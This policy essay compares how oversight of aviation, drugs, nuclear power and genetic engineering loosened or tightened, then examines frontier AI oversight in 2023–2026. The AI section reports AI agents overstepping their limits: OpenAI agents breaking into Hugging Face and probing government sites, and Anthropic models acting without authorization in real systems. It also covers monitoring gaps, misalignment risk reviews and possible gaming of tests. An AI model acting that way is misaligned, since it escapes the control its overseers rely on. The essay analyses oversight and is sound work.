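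The NRC had known since early 2001 that nozzles at similar plants were cracking. It asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and had in effect demanded proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman rejected that criticism and said the decision was a sound judgment of the risk.

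Resident inspectors did not prevent the lapse. They knew that boric acid was collecting on equipment but did not realize how serious it was, partly because such deposits were common. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its past inspections, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

Trust does not explain this failure well. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 46 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy and 48 percent opposed it. Pressure from Congress and the industry is a more likely influence. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici, who was in charge of the NRC's budget, threatened to cut it by about a third unless the agency became less burdensome. The NRC was redesigning its inspections while the acid was eating into the lid.

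### The executive order of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, with proposed rules due in nine months and final rules by November 2026. The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide on extending the life of an old one. It also called for a cap on the hourly fees the NRC can charge an applicant, so a slow review would cost the agency money. The FDA's deadlines came with extra fees to hire reviewers. This order instead called for staff cuts, though it allowed growth in some areas, such as licensing.

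In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without stating a cause. Another commissioner resigned that summer, and the Financial Times reported in August that almost 200 employees, out of fewer than 3,000, had left since January. These departures reduced the agency's capacity just as its workload was about to grow. Hanson's removal also threatened its independence, since the other commissioners could now expect to lose their jobs if they displeased the president.

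A second order, signed the same day, weakened the 1974 split. It created a program that let the Department of Energy authorize test reactors outside its own laboratories. The NRC was to offer a faster route to a commercial license for designs the department had tested.

Gallup found in 2025 that 61 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy, one point below the highest level it has recorded. In Pew's surveys, support for more nuclear plants rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025.

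### Was the old regulation excessive?

The order's supporters argue that the NRC counted the dangers of reactors but ignored the dangers of not building them. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths, mostly from air pollution, by replacing fossil fuels. As with the drug lag, nobody can identify the people affected. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its requirements while companies were building plants, which forced them to redo finished work. According to the order, only two reactors that the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

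Regulation is only part of the reason that American reactors are expensive. Engineers working for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of labor. In 2012 the NRC licensed two pairs of reactors, in Georgia and South Carolina. The Georgia pair opened about seven years late at more than twice the expected cost, and the owners in South Carolina gave up after spending about $9 billion. A faster licensing decision would not have prevented these problems, because they arose after both projects had their licenses.

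A serious accident can also hurt the industry far more than strict rules do. Before the Fukushima accident, reactors supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity. All of them had stopped within 14 months of the accident, according to World Nuclear News.

The critics are right that some reviews took too long, and a deadline does not weaken oversight if the agency has enough experts to meet it. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024, with large majorities in both parties, to license reactors more efficiently. The case for also cutting staff is much weaker, because decades of operation provide good evidence about existing reactors but little about new designs with different fuels and coolants. The 2025 order also told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that radiation risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. The evidence at very low doses is uncertain, but NAIIC described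 proportional risk as the international consensus, so the order is not based on an agreed finding that the danger is smaller.

### Trust as a cause

Oversight failed in both countries even without high public trust. NISA neglected the tsunami risk while most Japanese were uneasy about nuclear safety, and the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running when Americans were almost evenly divided. Despite public distrust after Fukushima, the NRA did not detect the fraud at Hamaoka on its own.

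The American changes of 2025 fit the theory better, since support was high and the NRC lost staff and independence. But people can support nuclear power without believing that it needs less checking. ABC News attributes growing acceptance in Japan to rising fuel costs, which give people a reason to want reactors even if they still fear them. Trump's order likewise justified the American changes mainly on grounds of energy supply and national security. Demand for electricity motivated the changes, and public support probably made them politically easier.

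Distrust can strengthen oversight or weaken it. In the United States, critics of the Atomic Energy Commission helped bring about an independent regulator. In Japan, fear of lawsuits and protests gave the utilities and their regulator, NISA, a reason to keep quiet about flaws. Japanese law made this worse until 2012, because a regulator who admitted that an old plant fell short of new standards would have helped the plant's opponents in court but could not have made the owner fix it.

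## AI oversight from 2023 to 2026

Nuclear regulators have had half a century to grow strict or lax. Governments began overseeing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, only in 2023, and by January 2025 the United States was already undoing part of its oversight. Capacity, activity and independence are still the relevant measures, though American AI oversight never had much of any of them to lose.

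### What governments can demand

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It grew out of a £100 million taskforce the government had set up that spring. The United States announced an institute with the same name that month, inside the federal agency that sets technical standards, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for its first year. Neither institute could make a company hand over a model, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release.

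The United States had one compulsory measure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never finished it.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes much further. It sets duties for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 the developers of the most powerful models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, too recently to judge the results. It can demand documents, test models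 itself and order companies to withdraw them from the European market, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the website TensorFeed, it covers models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law authorizes state officials to test a model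 before its release.

### Company frameworks and outside evaluators

A safety framework is an AI company's published set of rules for testing its models and responding if they prove dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. California later required such a document but let the company decide most of its content.

The large developers responded by writing separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices matched California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The new framework mainly covers released models and applies to internal ones only in some cases. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation,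 complained that it was weaker than the company's main framework and had no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Companies therefore tend to make their most ambitious promises in their own frameworks, which they can change more freely than the compliance documents.

Private evaluators do much of the outside checking of AI in the United States. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews companies' claims about their risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It covered AI agents used inside the companies, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

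Four rivals submitted to the same outside assessment, which was a real advance, but they did so by choice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators usually get non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Some evaluators also take money from the companies they assess, a conflict of interest that Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

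| Body | May demand | Gets only by consent |
|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Nothing | Models to test |
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, withdrawal from the market | Adherence to the code of practice |
| California | A published framework, incident reports | Models to test |
| Outside evaluators | Nothing | Models, records, interviews, permission to publish |

### The loosening of 2025 and early 2026

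President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House argued that the order put needless burdens on AI companies, which would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in AI. Dave and colleagues note that after the revocation, developers no longer had to report to the federal government.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would no longer face such limits.

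The new names are weak evidence that oversight decayed. Neither institute had any legal powers to lose, and the American center was still supposed to make voluntary testing agreements with developers. The British institute stayed active. On August 4, 2026, it reported that a new Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute published this finding even though it depends on leading AI companies for access to their models.

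The end of the American reporting duty was a clearer loss, because the federal government gave up information about the largest training runs when nobody had shown that those runs had become less dangerous. The loss was small in practice, since regular reporting had hardly begun. Supporters of the change could argue that the fears of 2023 were mostly speculative and that the amount of computing is a crude measure of danger. Both points have some merit, but they support a better rule, and the administration ended the old one without replacing it. In December 2025 Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies could not be expected to follow fifty different sets of rules.

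The European Union delayed its rules but did not drop them. Most of the duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved them to December 2, 2027, and moved the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards for compliance were not ready and many member countries had not yet set up their enforcement bodies. It also wanted to cut costs for European business. No regulator stopped any existing work, so the delay is more a failure to build capacity in time than a loss of capacity. It will look worse if the Union postpones the duties again.

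Anthropic loosened its own framework in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, according to a list of criticisms by Calvin reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that month that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

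Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to careless ones. But the argument is about competitors, and it would apply equally if the risk were rising. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The same 186-page report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic was giving the public more information than it had under the old framework, but weaker promises about what it would do with that information.

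Anthropic did not directly weaken public oversight when it withdrew its promise to pause, because a company's safety team is not an oversight institution. The withdrawal mattered because American governments had left so much to the companies. No federal law required Anthropic to pause, and nothing replaced its promise.

### The July break-in and the return of scrutiny

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's legal framework only partly covers internal agents like these.

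The break-in exposed a gap in OpenAI's own checks. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every case in which models used tools. OpenAI then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is a large continuing expense for a company under pressure to release products.

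OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its second reason for caution was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability that the company's framework defines. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the old version dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical.

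A month later OpenAI paused training again, from September 20 to October 1, after finding that its agents were exceeding their instructions and probing government websites. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Before the pause ended, the company also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

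OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the nuclear and aviation industries use, but calls this an aspiration because AI models are hard to predict. On November 18 it published safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. Its training now runs without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

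These were costly steps, and few companies in the earlier cases stopped their own work so quickly after a failure. But the steps gave much more work to OpenAI's internal safety staff than to any outside overseer. OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as a sufficient fix and when to start again. Under the framework Anthropic had abandoned in February, a company at least said beforehand what would make it pause. Axios reported that Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that had led OpenAI to pause.

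On July 30, after an urgent internal search of about 141,000 records of model activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which staff found in August only because they were assembling material for an outside review by METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR had no power to demand any of this.

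*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but did not publish it, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action on the break-in. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is strict or notice if officials later relax it. It may still guide good testing, and some details of tests for cyberattacks should probably stay confidential.

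California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state says the attack was a foreseeable result of weak protections, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Like the suits against Meta, this one comes after the event, but it could reveal internal documents. It might also give companies a reason to write less down, though a duty to produce safety documents would limit that.

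The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas would let Congress compel testimony and records that companies now share voluntarily. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide many votes, but strong legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need the signature of the president, who revoked the 2023 order.

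That order probably would not have prevented the July break-in, because it required companies to report large training runs and test results, and the failure was in how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents. But a government that had been receiving reports for three years might have known what questions to ask afterward.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15, the company did so, giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team. It also gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

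The comparison with banks leaves out the most important difference, that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke and, by its own admission, has staff with strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, but the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticize it fits less well with what METR has published.

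In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether a model could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no." METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

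Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the company's own admissions a case of unmonitored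 agents with access to sensitive resources.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, and quoting only the word "low" omits it. Safeguards that work may also keep the next model safe, but a model that is safe only because it is not yet capable enough becomes less safe with each improvement. The finding therefore does not justify relaxing scrutiny of later models.

Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the review as fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had started the review before the new access terms, so Anthropic could still have vetoed or redacted it. The company did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

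The two assessments that followed on November 5 used much more inside information, and Anthropic withheld more of it from the public. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which affects how soon more dangerous models might arrive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

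Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help rival developers go faster. This worry is plausible for a dangerous technology, but it is also convenient for a company with rivals. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what the public had not been told. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though less than twofold. In the version it gave METR, the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. As an independent reader, METR was able to publish the discrepancy, but not until November. It never asked for or received access to the unreleased models.

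METR became more independent within a month because it no longer needed permission to publish its conclusions, but the public was no better able to check them. More access will not solve everything, because nobody has settled how to measure whether an advanced model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. METR also has no approved design to compare a model with, as an FAA inspector does when checking a door plug.

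### Using AI without trusting it

Surveys from the period when oversight was loosening show that many people used AI but fewer trusted it. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 66 percent used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In wealthy countries, 39 percent were willing to trust it. Seventy percent of all respondents thought AI needed regulation. In the countries the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, trust had fallen as use rose.

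Trust in AI varies widely between countries. In a poll that the communications firm Edelman published in November 2025, 87 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67 percent in Brazil, 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in Britain and 32 percent in the United States. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 44 percent trusted their own government to regulate it, compared with 89 percent of Indians. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

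People can evidently depend on a technology they distrust. Some have little choice, because their employer requires AI or their search engine puts an AI answer at the top of the page. Others doubt that AI is safe for society but use it for tasks where a mistake would do little harm. Similarly, Americans' opinion of technology companies fell after 2015, but few people stopped using social media.

But Gillespie and colleagues also found that 66 percent of employees who used AI at work had relied on its answers without checking them. If trust means willingness to rely on something without checking, these employees acted as if they trusted AI, regardless of what they told pollsters. It might therefore still be true that oversight of AI weakens once people depend on it. For example, a government could become reluctant to order the withdrawal of a model that hospitals and banks use every day, even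 if nobody who works there thinks it is safe. This is not what happened in 2025, when the officials who loosened the rules talked about innovation and competition, not about how many people would suffer if a model went offline.

In the United States, scrutiny of AI loosened before the public trusted the technology and while most people wanted more rules, so trust was not the cause. This also shows that distrust alone does not protect oversight, since a large majority can want safety rules without basing their votes on the issue. Pressure for stricter oversight grew only after the break-in at Hugging Face gave people something specific to be angry about. Because Americans' trust in AI has never been high, the American record cannot show whether overseers would relax further if trust rose.

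China offers a rough comparison, since trust in AI is high there and the rules are compulsory. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The government has kept these requirements despite high trust. But this is weak evidence that strict oversight of dangerous models can last where trust is high, because the rules are aimed largely at political content and people in China may be wary of criticizing a national priority to a pollster.

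## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether trust is the cause

The older technologies have longer histories than AI, and public feeling about them has varied more, so comparing all seven cases gives a better test than AI alone. Nuclear power has two rows in the table because conditions in Japan and the United States differed so much.

| Case | Early scrutiny | When trust rose | What weakened | Evidence for the change | What followed |
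|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline inspection | FAA checks before and after an airline's first flight | No clear date; use grew throughout | Inspector numbers, 1981–83 | None; the FAA kept no data on what inspections found | Staffing recovered from 1984; ValuJet crash, 1996; flying kept getting safer |
| Aircraft certification | FAA dealt directly with engineers it appointed | During half a century of 737 flights | The FAA's independence from Boeing | None for the new flight software; a trial in 2025–26 for final inspections | Two crashes killed 346 people; stricter law, 2020 |
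| Prescription drugs | Weak until 1938, strict after 1962 | After the 1962 law | Safety monitoring fell behind approvals, 1992–2002; staff losses, 2025 | Good evidence that slow reviews cost lives; none for weak monitoring or job cuts | Vioxx withdrawal, 2004; new powers, 2007 |
| Internet | Light from the start | 1995–2015 | Congress lost its technology office, 1995 | None about risk | Facebook data scandal, 2018; new laws and trials |
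| Genetic engineering | Voluntary pause, 1974; strict NIH rules, 1976 | No clear rise before the rules loosened | Laboratory rules, 1978–82; public review of gene therapy, 1995–2019 | Strong for laboratory bacteria, weaker for gene therapy | No demonstrated harm from the exempted laboratory work; death of a trial patient, 1999 |
| Nuclear power, Japan | Regulator inside the ministry that promoted reactors | Never fully; 54 percent uneasy in 2009 | Regulator let safety upgrades slide | None | Fukushima, 2011; new regulator, 2012 |
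| Nuclear power, United States | Separate safety regulator from 1974 | Support near its record by 2025 | NRC staff and independence, 2025 | Long record for existing reactors, little for new designs | Too early to tell |
| AI | Voluntary tests and one American order, 2023 | Not in the United States | Federal reporting duty, January 2025 | None that the risk had fallen | Break-in by OpenAI agents, July 2026; calls for stricter rules |

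Trust does not reliably come before oversight weakens. With the internet, genetic engineering, Japanese reactors and AI, oversight was weak or loosened before the public trusted the technology. Harm predicts changes in oversight much better than trust does. Governments repeatedly tightened their oversight of drugs, reactors and aircraft after people were hurt or a disaster nearly happened, while oversight loosened less predictably.

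None of the seven is a clear case of officials cutting oversight because of a technology's good record after public trust in it had risen. NIH came close in 1995, when it narrowed its review of gene therapy partly because the feared harms had not appeared, but there is no sign that the public had come to trust gene therapy by then.

### Fading attention

The economist Anthony Downs offered an explanation that doesn't depend on trust. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which experts know about a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then alarms people, who at first expect a quick solution. They gradually realize how much the solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some get discouraged and others get bored, without concluding that the danger has passed, and a newer problem takes the old one's place.

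Some of the lapses in oversight after disasters look like this. The FAA was slow to carry out its reforms after the ValuJet crash, and Congress gave Boeing an exemption from its own new cockpit rule.

But Downs also expected that agencies and programs created during a public alarm would outlast it, and many did. The FDA still requires proof that a drug works, more than sixty years after thalidomide. Fading attention is also a poor explanation for the timing of the largest cuts. Nobody has shown that interest in medicines dropped just before the FDA lost staff in 2025, and the FAA began rebuilding its inspector force in 1984, twelve years before the ValuJet crash.

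### Capture and the proof it needs

Industry influence is the most popular alternative explanation, and people often assert it on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers treat a plausible story of capture as proof. One of their examples is an 1892 letter that influenced Bernstein's work on the life cycle of commissions. In it, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the older the commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." The letter is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

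To meet the book's standard of proof, a scholar has to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to cause it. Without this evidence, a rule that suits large companies could just as well have survived through inertia or public support.

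Japan before Fukushima comes closest to meeting that standard, since the regulator knew about the tsunami danger and the utilities lobbied against binding rules. Boeing's influence over FAA managers is also well documented, though the managers' reasons are harder to establish. The American drug law of 1992 doesn't meet the standard, because others besides the companies wanted faster reviews. The FAA's staff cuts of the early 1980s don't either, since there is no evidence that airlines caused them.

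Capture might still explain why oversight decays with time. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, supplied a mechanism that Bernstein's account had lacked. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2010) explain the reasoning in *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation*. A legislature depends on an agency to find out things about a firm, such as its true costs, and the agency can keep quiet about what it finds. The firm would reward that silence, but the bargain is probably illegal, so neither side can go to court if the other breaks it. The bargain holds only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other and would lose more later than they would gain by cheating now.

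Suppose a firm owes an official a favor that would cost it $10 million, and each further year of the official's silence is worth $4 million to the firm. If the firm expects to deal with the official for only two more years, breaking its promise saves $10 million and loses $8 million. The official foresees this and won't keep quiet in the first place. If the firm expects ten more years, it would lose $40 million by cheating, so the bargain can hold. A firm that cares little about the future would cheat in both situations. The bargain therefore depends on frequent dealings, a long expected relationship and patience, not on the public's trust in the firm.

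In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) argue that jobs can enforce such a bargain better than bribes. A firm has to hide a bribe, but it can hire a former regulator openly, which shows current regulators that leniency is rewarded. They cite Tabakovic and Wollmann's finding that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined. But among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, those who enforced the law more aggressively were slightly more likely to join law firms later, perhaps because they had shown their skill.

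The direct tests do not support the idea that long relationships corrupt regulators. Leaver found that longer terms for American electricity regulators were associated with lower prices for consumers, the opposite of what we would expect if long relationships made regulators softer on companies. Estache and Wren-Lewis report Leaver's explanation that regulators near the end of a term worry about their next job and avoid fights in which a company might prove them wrong. Dnes and Seaton looked for a life cycle of capture in British electricity regulation and found no evidence either way. Both studies are about electricity, where a regulator's main decisions concern money, so they are only an indirect guide to safety inspection.

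The model also assumes that the agency hides information from the legislature. That fits the Boeing employee with FAA authority who agreed to describe the new flight software as an addition to an old system. It doesn't fit the simulator result that Boeing apparently never gave the FAA, or the earthquake data that Chubu Electric falsified. In those cases the company misled the regulator, which a company can do without having captured it. Rotating the officials would not have helped much.

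### Normalization of deviance and the clean record

Overseers can also fool themselves. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had recorded erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those shuttles came back, managers gradually accepted the erosion as normal. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might make the seals fail. By then, Barkett and colleagues write, the burden of proof had reversed, and anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

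They identify four conditions that let this happen: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, divisions within an organization that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and weakening independent oversight. They also cite a systematic review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found such drift in every sector. The studies may well overrepresent organizations where something went wrong, so the review shows that drift happens in many industries but not how common it is.

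False assurance is the part of the theory closest to the belief that success weakens oversight. An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an inspectorate carries out 100 inspections a year, and the chance of a serious accident is 2 percent a year. That chance rises in a straight line as inspections fall, reaching 20 percent with no inspections. After each year without an accident, officials cut inspections by 10 percent.

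| Year | Inspections | Risk that year | Chance of an accident by then | Same chance with inspections held at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 73 | 7% | 17% | 8% |
| 7 | 53 | 10% | 38% | 13% |
| 10 | 39 | 13% | 58% | 18% |

No single cut looks reckless. The first adds less than two percentage points to the yearly risk, and officials can point to an accident-free record each time. About 48 percent of inspectorates that made these cuts would still have had no accident at the start of the tenth year, so their officials would seem to have been right.

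Their record is very weak evidence, however. At the usual 95 percent confidence, nine clean years rule out only a yearly risk above 28 percent, because at that risk nine clean years in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. In this example the yearly risk would be 20 percent with no inspections at all, so the officials would have had about a 13 percent chance of seeing the same nine years without any inspectors.

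Ruling out a yearly risk above 2 percent would take 149 years without an incident at one site. An inspectorate with 50 similar sites could collect that much experience in three years. The evidence on laboratory bacteria was much better than that on most other technologies partly because thousands of laboratories were doing the same kind of work. There are far fewer reactors or frontier AI developers, and some of the earlier experience no longer applies when a new reactor design or model is introduced.

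The example assumes that inspections prevent accidents. If inspections had no effect, cutting them would be harmless, but the accident record would look the same for years in either case. Officials therefore need other evidence to tell whether inspections work.

Some of the cases show this kind of reasoning. Inspectors at Davis-Besse saw boric acid so often that it stopped alarming them. In 1993 the FAA refused to require fire detectors in cargo holds after a cost-benefit test that gave little weight to rare deaths. But a clean record cannot explain the FDA's 2025 cuts, because the people who made them gave other reasons.

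### Elections and the public mood

Weingast's work on congressional budgets had suggested that agencies weaken when voters lose interest and revive when they care again. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) built a model of bank regulation in which elections make such swings larger than the public mood alone would. A politician limits how much of their money banks may put into risky assets. Bankers want no limit, because other people bear part of the loss if the investments fail badly enough. The best limit depends on how large the losses could be, which a competent politician knows. Voters have only a general feeling about it, and an incompetent politician knows no more than they do.

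Voters want to reelect the competent politician, but they can judge her only by the limit she sets, and an incompetent rival might copy it. She can prevent this by going further than the facts justify, setting too loose a limit when she knows the losses would be small and too tight a limit when she knows they would be large. This is risky for her too, but less so than for someone who is guessing. The result is too little regulation in good times and too much in bad times, even without lobbying.

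This requires that politicians differ in competence, that voters care about the difference but cannot judge the risk themselves, and that politicians also care about the public's welfare. If politicians valued holding office above everything else, an incompetent one would copy any policy, however harmful, and the signal would stop working. Almasi and colleagues also find that the problem gets worse as voters become more polarized.

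In the model, if the public is very confident but the competent politician knows that the danger is high, she sets the right, strict limit. She doesn't need to exaggerate, because an incompetent politician who shared the public's confidence would find that limit too strict to copy. So public trust does not make leaders in the model ignore a danger they know about, and the leaders who go wrong are those who know only what the public knows.

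Real politicians have ignored warnings. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, Brooksley Born, head of the US commodity futures regulator, wanted to regulate derivatives that banks traded privately. The administration backed a law to protect that market from her agency, and she resigned. Either the politicians didn't believe her or something outside the model, such as lobbying, mattered more.

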